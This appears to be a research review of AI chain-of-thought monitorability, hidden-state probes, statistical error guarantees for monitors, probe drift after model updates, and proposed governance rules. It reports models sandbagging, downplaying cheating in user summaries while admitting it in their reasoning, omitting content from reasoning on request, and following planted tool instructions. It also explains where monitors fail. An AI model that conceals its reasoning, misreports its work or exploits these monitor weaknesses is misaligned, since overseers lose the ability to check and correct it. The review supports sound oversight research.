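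Chance can distort these scores. If a hint has no effect, p₁ will still come out above p₀ about half the time, and the monitor will lose points for missing an effect that doesn't exist. In an OpenAI test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the intervention had almost stopped affecting the model by then, so the score mostly reflected noise. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and score the monitor on the other 40%, because using the same runs for both would favor problems in which chance had exaggerated the effect. If fewer than 10% of the problems show a clear effect, they report no score.

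A high score doesn't require a complete record of the model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow the calculation if it can supply that fact itself.

### How well written reasoning works now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the monitor for both. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or all of these. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors limited to actions, and they generally improved as the model wrote more. But they did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, even when they could also see the actions.

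Most of the decline comes from missing text. Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often omit the evidence a monitor needs. On several tests, the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares longer chains of equal length. But an overseer has to work with whatever the model writes in normal use, and at medium reasoning effort Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower on almost every test.

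On two tests, Astra scores lower even when it writes at length. In one of them, an intervention test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, the intervention shifts Astra's answers, but the reason given in its chain of thought seems unrelated to the intervention. Wording also matters. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary modularization, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

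Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Two tests showed a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. Some of the other gains came from flaws in the tests, and one came mainly from two cases the monitor missed for Sol.

A model that is harder to monitor may still behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But if those flags came from a monitor that misses more of Astra's misaligned behaviour than Sol's, Astra would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI's separate alignment tests also favour Astra, and they are better evidence if they check the model's actions directly.

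Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies, also point to a decline. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve, without written working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model tested before it, the figure was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

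### The same hints with written and latent reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues compared written and latent reasoning using four versions of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. One version answers immediately, one writes out its steps, and the other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, use continuous thoughts. Each answered math problems from GSM8k and multiple-choice common-sense questions from ECQA.

The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so their answers didn't vary by chance. One run with the hint and one without were therefore enough to label each case. If a model answers 45 to John's problem without the hint and 60 with it, the case is positive. If it answers 60 both times, the case is negative, even if the model copied the 60 in the second run. The label records whether the hint changed the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used the hint.

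The test used only correct hints. Wrong hints would have made the monitor's job too easy, because an answer that matches a wrong hint very likely came from the hint. CODI and SIM-CoT seldom give a particular wrong answer by themselves; their answers matched a randomly chosen wrong hint less than 1% of the time on GSM8k and less than 10% on ECQA.

The published CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't rely on hints in math. A correct hint even reduced CODI's accuracy on GSM8k from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions further on questions with hints, until each was more than 90% accurate with a correct hint and about as accurate as before without one. During this training, they saved copies that relied on hints to different degrees and tested the monitors on all of them.

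The simplest monitor flags every answer that matches the hint. Another is an off-the-shelf language model, Qwen3-14B, which is given the written steps and asked whether the hint steered the answer. The other two monitors were trained on labelled examples. One is a language model that reads the question and the response, sometimes with a translation of the continuous thoughts produced by the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. The other is a probe on the hidden states at the answer.

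The table shows the average AUROC of the monitors trained on labelled examples. Their training questions were like those in GSM8k and ECQA and did not include any from SVAMP (math) or SIQA (social situations). The GSM8k and ECQA figures come from subtracting the published changes from the published SVAMP and SIQA scores, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
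|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning steps | Question and answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning steps | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | Question, steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Question and answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | The same, plus logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
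| CODI | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Question and answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | The same, plus logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | The same, plus decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On GSM8k, a probe that reads hidden states makes up for the missing text. It scores 0.90 or 0.91 on every version of the model, close to the 0.92 of a monitor that reads written steps. On ECQA, written steps give the monitor no advantage. The monitor that reads them scores 0.68, and the monitors that see only the question and the answer score higher on the other three versions.

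### Contradictions between the steps and the answer

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a hint leaves a visible contradiction. In one math problem, the model's written steps ended with 16/20\*100=80, but it then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of cases where a hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of the other cases.

A monitor that only checked whether the last step contradicts the answer would have a g-mean² of about 0.79 × 0.96 = 0.76. Its AUROC would be the average of the same two rates, about 0.88, which matches Qwen3-14B's score.

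In ECQA, a mismatch means that the reasoning never mentions the chosen option. This happened in 26% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 7% of the others, for a g-mean² of 0.24, no better than flagging half the answers at random. Common-sense questions often allow plausible arguments for more than one option, so the model can argue for the hinted one. To test this explanation, the researchers took the cases where the hint had changed the answer and replaced their reasoning with reasoning from random other questions, which forces a mismatch. The monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

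Astra's results on the patient-opinion test look similar, because the model also wrote a plausible case for an answer that something else had influenced. More text doesn't help a monitor much if the text would look the same with or without that influence.

On GSM8k, translating the continuous thoughts with the logit lens raises the monitor's score from 0.81 to 0.89 for both CODI and SIM-CoT, and the translated tokens often include numbers from the correct calculation. SIM-CoT's decoder raises the score only to 0.83, even though it was trained to write out the steps. In one problem, 198 of James's 600 newspapers go to District A, 209 to District C and the rest to District B. The model correctly answered that District B gets 193, but the decoder's output included 1980-198=1710 and 216/3=72.

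On ECQA, the decoder failed completely. For a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, it repeatedly printed "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing continuous thoughts doesn't reduce accuracy on question answering, so these thoughts may have contained little to translate.

### Monitors on unfamiliar questions

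In practice, a monitor will be used on questions unlike those it was trained on. For math, moving to SVAMP did little harm to the probes. The probe for the model with written steps stayed at 0.91, while those for CODI and SIM-CoT dropped to 0.87 and 0.85. Translation with the logit lens helped much less on SVAMP, improving the monitor's score by 0.02 for CODI and 0.01 for SIM-CoT, compared with 0.08 for each on GSM8k. For SIM-CoT, the most common tokens from the lens on SVAMP were forms of the word "answer".

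The common-sense results were much worse. On SIQA, the score of CODI's probe fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and that of SIM-CoT's probe fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Flagging every SIM-CoT answer that matched the hint would have scored 0.63. The score of the probe for the model with written steps fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. Testing SIM-CoT's probe only on ECQA would not have revealed its drop on SIQA.

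### What the comparison supports

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the form of reasoning. The GSM8k results support this well. The probes score almost the same on every version of the model, and an overseer of CODI gains 0.09 by reading the hidden states instead of the answer. On ECQA, the probes' scores range from 0.78 to 0.94, so the version of the model clearly matters, but the model with written steps scores between CODI and SIM-CoT, and neither form of reasoning has a consistent advantage. Only the drop on SIQA is evidence against latent reasoning specifically, and it comes from a single pair of datasets.

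The probe for the version without any reasoning steps does as well as any other, so a probe at the answer can succeed without reading latent reasoning. The hidden states at the answer come from ordinary forward passes, which all four versions have. Ferreira and colleagues also tested monitors that could use only the reasoning itself. On GSM8K, the text monitor mostly beat the probe for written steps, while the probe beat the monitor reading translated text for continuous thoughts. On ECQA, the probes did somewhat better than the text monitors, but scores were generally lower. The continuous thoughts therefore contain some evidence of hint-reliance, though the strongest results come from the answer.

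The trained monitors may also have done well just by recognizing questions that are too hard for the model. Every hint was correct, so a case is positive exactly when the model gets the question wrong without the hint and right with it. This shortcut would explain why the text monitor for the version without reasoning steps scored 0.87 on GSM8k from just the question and the answer, while flagging every answer that matched the hint scored about 0.74. A test on questions of similar difficulty would show how much of the probes' success comes from the same shortcut.

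The experiment covers one billion-parameter model and one behaviour, which the researchers had trained into it. They didn't test a recurrent-depth model, where an overseer would also have to choose which loops to read. Larger models may leave fewer obvious contradictions in their written steps, which would weaken the text monitor. They may also represent hint-reliance differently, which could help or hurt the probe. A probe that reads the answer gives no warning earlier in the reasoning, whereas Ramjee's probes on MoralChain picked up a signal at the first continuous thought. An overseer could still use the answer probe to hold back a reply.

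### What a written trace offers beyond a probe

Ferreira and colleagues had to run 1,500 questions with and without hints to label the training data for their math probe. Qwen3-14B needed no labelled examples, only a prompt that described the signs of hint-reliance, to score 0.88 on GSM8k and 0.87 on SVAMP from the written steps. To look for something else, an overseer could change the prompt and rerun the monitor on the same stored text, but with CODI they would need new labels and a new probe.

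Written reasoning can also reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. According to the news site Forkast, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted cheating strategies in its summaries for users but described them as cheating in its chain of thought. Monitors that read the reasoning were also significantly more reliable than monitors that saw only actions. Someone reading a transcript for another reason could notice the word "cheating" and investigate. A probe for hint-reliance would give only a hint-reliance score, and someone would have to think of cheating in advance to train a probe for it.

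This matters most when honest and dishonest behaviour look the same from the outside. OpenAI notes that if a model does poor safety research, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or did badly on purpose. A probe might tell the difference, but researchers need known examples of both to train it. They can create some deliberate failures by instructing a model to underperform. For failures without such instructions, the chain of thought is often the best available source of labels, so probes are harder to train for a model that reasons without writing.

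A model that writes out its steps gives the overseer both text and hidden states. On GSM8k, text monitors and hidden-state monitors both score above 0.9. If they miss different cases, an overseer could catch more by using both. When they disagree, someone can read the steps to find out why. With CODI, the only text to read is a translation of hidden states, which can repeat the probe's mistakes and introduce new ones.

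## What guarantee a probe can give

An overseer who withholds replies based on a probe's score needs to know how often the score will be wrong. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, not how often it errs at the threshold the overseer uses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an extreme example in which an AI agent received a tool result containing planted instructions, and a probe on the agent's hidden states had to predict whether the agent would follow them. The probe ranked single attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

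A firmer claim about a probe's future errors can be based on a test with fresh labelled cases, a threshold calibrated by conformal prediction, a known model of how the property changes, or a proof that covers every input.

### Error bounds from held-out tests

The simplest guarantee comes from testing the finished probe on labelled cases that played no part in building it. Suppose the probe flags all of 300 positive cases, such as answers that relied on a hint. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss is

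(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1%, this chance is 4.9%, and at higher miss rates it is smaller still. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is therefore below about 1%. Someone who reports bounds in this way will be wrong at most about one time in twenty. The number of error-free cases needed is

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the error rate to rule out and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 cases, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. A few misses weaken the bound without destroying it. Three misses in 300 cases give an upper limit of about 2.6%.

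The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases the probe will be used on later. It also assumes that nobody adjusted the probe or its threshold after seeing the results. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had thousands of readings but only 23 independent clean task templates for calibration. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so Gao set no threshold.

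### Rare cases and repeated readings

A probe with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are bad, and a probe detects 95% of the bad ones with a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 95 bad transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 others, so under 1% of its alarms are real. The probe is still useful if a slower check can follow, because that check has to cover about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 31,500 clean transcripts with no false alarms.

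Bad transcripts are much harder to find than clean ones. If 100 in every million are bad, someone would have to label about three million transcripts to collect 300 bad ones. Researchers therefore create bad transcripts, as Ferreira and colleagues did by training models to rely on hints. A bound on the miss rate then holds for the created cases, but the test alone doesn't show how well it carries over to natural ones. This is the main weakness of held-out bounds for serious misbehaviour.

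Repeated readings cause a different problem. If a probe has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step and a run has 500 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A looped transformer that runs 32 loops per word produces 500 readings within 16 words. Those readings are not independent, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. Gao points out that the chance of at least one error in a run can then lie anywhere between the rate for one step and the sum over all steps, here 0.1% to 50%. An overseer therefore can't work out the error rate per run from the error rate per step. The overseer can instead measure it by testing the probe on whole runs and treating the highest score in each run as a single reading.

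### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past scores to choose a threshold with a known error rate. The developer collects n clean runs, called the calibration set, and records the highest score in each. The threshold must satisfy

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of calibration runs that score above it and α is the false alarm rate the developer will accept. With 999 runs and a limit of 1%, k can be 9, so the threshold sits at the tenth-highest score. A new clean run is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies this rule to a probe on the hidden states of models that control robots.

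The argument doesn't depend on how the probe works, but it requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but runs recorded before a model update and a run recorded after it generally don't. Cleaning the data can also break the condition, and *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns against keeping only the calibration examples that the model answered correctly.

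The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. By the formula Gao uses, about one in twenty sets of 999 runs would give a true false alarm rate above 1.6%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that holds on average, like this one, from one that holds with high probability, which needs a stricter threshold. In the example, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% has to raise the threshold to the fifth-highest score, so the probe will miss more bad runs.

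The guaranteed false alarm rate is also an average over different kinds of run. If the overall rate is 1% and a tenth of clean runs belong to some unusual group, every false alarm could fall in that group, giving it a rate of 10%. Gao found a similar pattern in a monitor that read the agent's visible history. Its false alarm rate was 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, though the Slack figure is based on only two false alarms. Calibrating each group separately solves the problem if every group has enough runs.

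A guarantee that limits a probe's false alarms does not limit its misses. Even a probe that produced random numbers could satisfy it. Schirmer and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a small model's solutions to math problems, both at a false alarm rate near 30%. Scores from a separate network trained to check solutions flagged more than 90% of the wrong ones, while scores based on the model's own token probabilities flagged about half. To limit misses as well, a developer has to calibrate the probe on cases it should flag. The robot study does this with exact binomial tests and sets no threshold if none meets both limits.

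Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible labels instead of an alarm. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with a probe for whether statements are true. The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. If the set for John's answer of 60 contains both "relied on the hint" and "did not rely on it", the probe has not distinguished between them, and the overseer can send the case to a person. An empty set means the case resembles neither kind. A poor probe can meet the guarantee by returning both labels nearly every time, but the overseer would notice.

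### Observer-style bounds

Control engineers can often limit an estimate's error without drawing any sample. When a disturbance w pushes the state at each step, the error of a Luenberger observer follows

e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t) + w(t)

*Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) writes the result, for an observer that starts without error, as a sum of past disturbances:

e(t) = Σᵢ (A − LC)ⁱ⁻¹ w(t − i), for i = 1, …, t

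In the earlier one-number example, A − LC was 0.4. If no disturbance is larger than 0.3, the error cannot exceed 0.3 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 0.5. This holds for every sequence of disturbances within the limit, including sequences too rare to appear in a test.

The engineer needs equations for how the state changes and how the sensor responds, plus a limit on the disturbances. A probe would need a similar model of how a property such as reliance on a hint changes from one continuous thought to the next. No probe study appears to have supplied one. The filter in *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* comes closest, but its error analysis assumes regularity conditions and concerns the hidden states themselves rather than such a property.

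Even a good rule would leave a second gap, because no measurement of the property is available to correct a probe's estimate while the probe is in use. When the hidden states are fully logged, the error comes from inferring the property from the state, so a limit on disturbances to the state doesn't limit that error.

Engineers face a milder version of this difficulty when they train an observer from data. *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems* (2026) gives a probabilistic error bound for runs that come from the same distribution as the training runs, and held-out tests rely on the same assumption. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for a learned observer of a physical system with known equations. The bound uses quantities that can be certified over a chosen region, such as the largest reconstruction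 error and a limit on how sharply the network's output can change.

### Worst-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee would cover every permitted input. Formal verification tries to prove such guarantees mathematically. Many verification tools calculate the range of values that each number in a network can take across a whole region of inputs. These ranges tend to grow too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a tool that tracks only ranges will calculate that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better tools track more of the relationships between numbers, but in deep transformers the remaining errors accumulate until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

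In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's image-recognition transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible. The tools have to prove that the model's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255. Llama 3.2 1B, the model Ferreira and colleagues studied, is more than 10,000 times larger than any of these transformers. The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2, but it is a convolutional image network without attention. The tools may improve quickly, since a two-person team built the one that came second in two months, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

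Language adds a difficulty that images don't have, since nobody has found a good equivalent of a tiny change in every pixel. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid it by verifying only the last step of a classifier, which has the same form as a basic probe. They draw a box around the hidden states of known harmful prompts and compute the lowest score anywhere inside it:

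lowest score = σ(Σᵢ min(wᵢ lᵢ, wᵢ uᵢ) + b)

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of the box for the i-th number. Take a probe with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1, and let the first number range from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 0.5. The lowest sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe provably flags every vector in the box. If the second number can reach 1.5, the lowest score drops to 0.38 and the proof fails.

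Kezins and colleagues tried this on three toxicity classifiers that they had trained, and none passed. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.99, yet some of the known harmful prompts used to draw its box scored below 0.07. Testing a larger sample would also have revealed these low scores, without any proof. The single box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held back for testing. Even a successful proof would have covered only vectors inside the box, without showing that a new harmful prompt would produce one of them.

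*BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language models, notes that researchers generally consider sound verification of a whole model infeasible at that scale. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which uses control theory to steer hidden states away from unsafe regions, disclaims a worst-case guarantee because safety data are finite while the possible states are extremely numerous, and because a state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text after the remaining layers process it.

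A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. We have such a statement for reliance on a hint but not for an intention to deceive, so faster verification tools alone would not provide a guarantee against deception.

### What breaks the assumptions

A probe's performance on past cases is not a reliable guide to its performance on new tasks. Ferreira and colleagues found that their probes' AUROC dropped on unfamiliar common-sense questions, and Kramár and colleagues call robustness to such shifts a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers. Formally calibrating the threshold does not solve this problem. In Gao's test with planted instructions, the calibration data supported a false alarm rate below 10%, but the probe raised false alarms on 18.7% of the test cases. If both sets had come from the same source, the probability of a rate that high would have been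 about 0.2%.

Retraining a model can make an existing probe less accurate even when the tasks stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two ordinary language models, changed the models and tested the old probes again. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases when the weights were stored with less precision, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Probes for private information declined most and probes for refusals least. Newly trained probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the hidden states but in a form the old probes couldn't detect.

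A stable AUROC doesn't mean that an old threshold still works. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, while many more cases cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 18 combinations of model update and dataset, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. An update between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct instead reduced the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74% to 37%, which is more dangerous because missed prompts attract no complaints. Duan, and Shire and Kim, tested ordinary transformers, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on a continuous-thought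 or looped model.

If the labels are wrong, a probe's measured error rate can be statistically sound and still differ from its real error rate. Suppose a probe misses only 1% of the cases labelled positive, but the labels overlook a tenth of the cases that really are positive. If the probe has learned to overlook them too, its real miss rate is about 11%, and a larger test with the same labels would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

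If a model's training rewards low probe scores, the scores can fall while the behaviour continues, and error rates measured beforehand no longer apply.

### What an overseer can detect

The most direct way to check whether a probe's error rates still hold is to test it on newly labelled cases from current use. For a probe that detects reliance on hints, the overseer can repeat the intervention test on recent prompts, and a few hundred cases would show whether the error rates have changed much. When the probe looks for rare misbehaviour, a random sample will contain mostly clean cases, so it can reveal a rise in false alarms long before it reveals a rise in misses. New samples also can't expose a faulty labelling rule if the overseer uses the same rule to label them. Finding that fault requires other evidence, such as the results of patching or steering the hidden states.

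Drift tests need no labels. They compare recent inputs, hidden states or scores with an older reference set and raise an alert when the two differ. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a test whose user can set the false alarm rate. The test provably detects harmful changes, but only under assumptions about the change and the true labels. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) found that frequent testing brings back the problem of repeated readings with five common methods. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests reduces false alerts but makes the tests less sensitive. Even when a drift test correctly detects no change, the probe can remain unreliable on rare cases that its training data barely covered, as *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes.

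After a model update, the overseer can check specifically for a change in the false alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. Suppose the probe's scores on these prompts had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, with the threshold at 2.33, which about 1% of a bell-shaped distribution exceeds. If the average rises to 1, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above it, and about 9% of harmless prompts will exceed it. Shire and Kim used this calculation to flag updates that had at least doubled or halved the false alarm rate. In their first group of updates, it flagged 92% of the damaged probes and cleared 90% of the others, while a check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the damaged probes.

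Recalibration repairs much of this damage. When Shire and Kim chose a new threshold from about 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the false alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. More elaborate repairs also need a new threshold. Duan restored the AUROC of every failed probe in one set of tests by mapping the new model's hidden states back to the old model's, but Shire and Kim found that one common type of map left the false alarm rate far from its target in all 27 of their comparisons. A new threshold doesn't show how many harmful cases the probe now misses, so the overseer also has to rerun the probe on known harmful cases.

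Recalibrating a probe after a model update is easier when the label describes the prompt. A harmful request is still harmful after the update, so its label can stay. A label for reliance on a hint describes what the model did, and an updated model may follow hints it used to ignore. So before recalibrating a probe on reasoning, the overseer has to rerun the intervention test and relabel both the positive and the clean cases.

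| Guarantee | Assumption | Evidence needed | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out bound, such as a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence | Independent test cases from the same source as future ones, with the probe and threshold fixed in advance | 299 labelled positive cases without a miss | New tasks, further training of the model, labels that miss the real target |
| Conformal threshold, such as false alarms on at most 1% of clean runs on average | Calibration runs and future clean runs are exchangeable | At least 99 clean runs, each reduced to its highest score | New tasks, further training, filtered calibration data |
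| Observer-style bound, in which the size of the disturbances limits the error | Correct equations for the property and the measurements, and a limit on disturbances | A tested model of how the property changes, which no probe study appears to supply | Wrong equations or a disturbance above the limit |
| Worst-case guarantee for all inputs in a region | An exact definition of the property and the region | A proof that covers both model and probe, which current tools can't produce for large language models | Any change to the weights, inputs outside the region, a definition that misses the real target |

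## What rules can rest on these measurements

A rule about latent reasoning needs something to measure, a level that counts as a breach, and a way for outsiders to check the result. The proposals made since 2025 cover limits on a model's architecture, reports about it, tests before release, and access for outside evaluators.

| Rule | Who measures | What counts as a breach | How to check it without publishing the design |
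|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on architecture | The developer, before training | A depth above the limit, or any use of a banned design | An auditor runs a public counting program at the developer's site and takes away only the total |
| Duty to report | The developer | A missing or false report | Evaluators interview employees and compare their accounts with the report |
| Test of monitorability | The developer, an outside evaluator or both | A score below the minimum, or a drop larger than the permitted margin | An evaluator repeats the tests under a confidentiality agreement |
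| Access for evaluators | The evaluator | Refused, late or incomplete access | The evaluator publishes what it asked for and what it got |

A developer can check a design against a depth limit before training any model. Tests of monitorability require at least a pilot model, and abandoning a full-size model that fails one is expensive.

### Limits on architecture

*Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends, all else equal, designs that need written text for long reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. Because this recommendation sets no numerical limit and allows exceptions, no developer could clearly breach it.

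A rule could use opaque serial depth as its measure. The program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues computes a bound on this depth from a model's code, so an auditor could run it without taking a copy of the code. The auditor would still have to confirm that the code belongs to the model the company uses.

Any limit on depth would have to specify how levels are counted, since two methods give 1,954 and 4,490 levels for the same Gemma model. It would also need an exception for steps like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repeated normalization, which adds 12,200 levels but can't hold any reasoning. The limit would need regular review, because if published models keep getting deeper by about 22% a year, a limit at twice today's depth would rule out ordinary models within four years, even if nobody used a loop.

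A depth limit also does not address other causes of declining monitorability. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three for OpenAI's models. Their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. If he is right, the next models could be harder to monitor even if they are no deeper.

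### Reporting duties

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could report. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Prototypes matter because a company can drop a design more easily while it is still experimental.

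Companies would publish a rough distribution of depths across these models without having to publish the designs. Ideally, the figures would include the greatest depth among models in real use and the depth of those that staff use widely. Outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to the evaluators. This protects trade secrets, but it works only if the employees who know the design feel free to talk. The evaluators would depend less on interviews if they could also run a counting program.

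Measuring depth can miss communication between models, because agents that share some of the data attention stores can pass information in hidden states while adding little to the longest path. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to disclose whether their agents exchange hidden states, keep shared memories as hidden states, or read one another's attention data.

It also suggests comparing no-CoT capability with overall capability. Suppose that in past models, each extra point on an overall capability index came with one extra point on the same index without written reasoning. If a new design adds four points overall and nine without written reasoning, it is five points above the trend, a sign that it especially improves unwritten reasoning. Nobody needs to see the architecture to make this comparison, but the developer has to train the models properly to answer without writing, or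 their scores without written reasoning will be too low.

Under the same proposal, each company would publish a policy on architecture that states which designs might enable much more latent reasoning, what evidence would show that such a design doesn't reduce monitorability, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research computing and staff goes into these designs, so that outsiders could object before the company has a product to defend.

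In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers publish the results, methods and limitations of monitorability tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They made no recommendation on whether to show users the chains of thought. The Forum declines to recommend showing them, because publicity would pressure developers to make the text look good. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chains of thought of its first reasoning model mainly for this reason, and secondarily to prevent competitors from copying them. Developers can avoid this pressure by publishing scores and methods while evaluators read the transcripts in private.

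According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers send the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models, the evaluation results that Korbak and colleagues asked them to report. A confidential filing can contain details that a company wouldn't publish in a system card. But a duty to file a monitorability result doesn't by itself set a minimum score, so a developer could report a steep decline and still comply.

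In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI says the document works alongside its older Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond current law. A limit on lost monitorability that no law requires would therefore fit best in the Preparedness Framework, which the company writes and can revise by itself.

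### Tests before release

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh monitorability alongside capability and safety when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability declined during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version, or might accept a small decline in return for a large improvement in the model's behaviour. The Forum gives the example of rejecting a change that makes a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. In both documents, the developer decides how much monitorability to give up for a given improvement.

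OpenAI goes a little further in the Astra system card, saying it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. A leading developer has thus publicly accepted, in principle, that a loss of monitorability can be a reason to stop. But as the commitment is written, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had broken it.

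Neither the size of the limit nor the way to measure it is specified. Astra can score close to GPT-5.6 Sol or clearly below it, depending on whether OpenAI compares chains of thought of equal length or those the models write in normal use. Astra could therefore meet the same limit on one comparison and miss it on the other. "Monitoring" might also mean monitors that read only the chain of thought or monitors that also see the model's actions.

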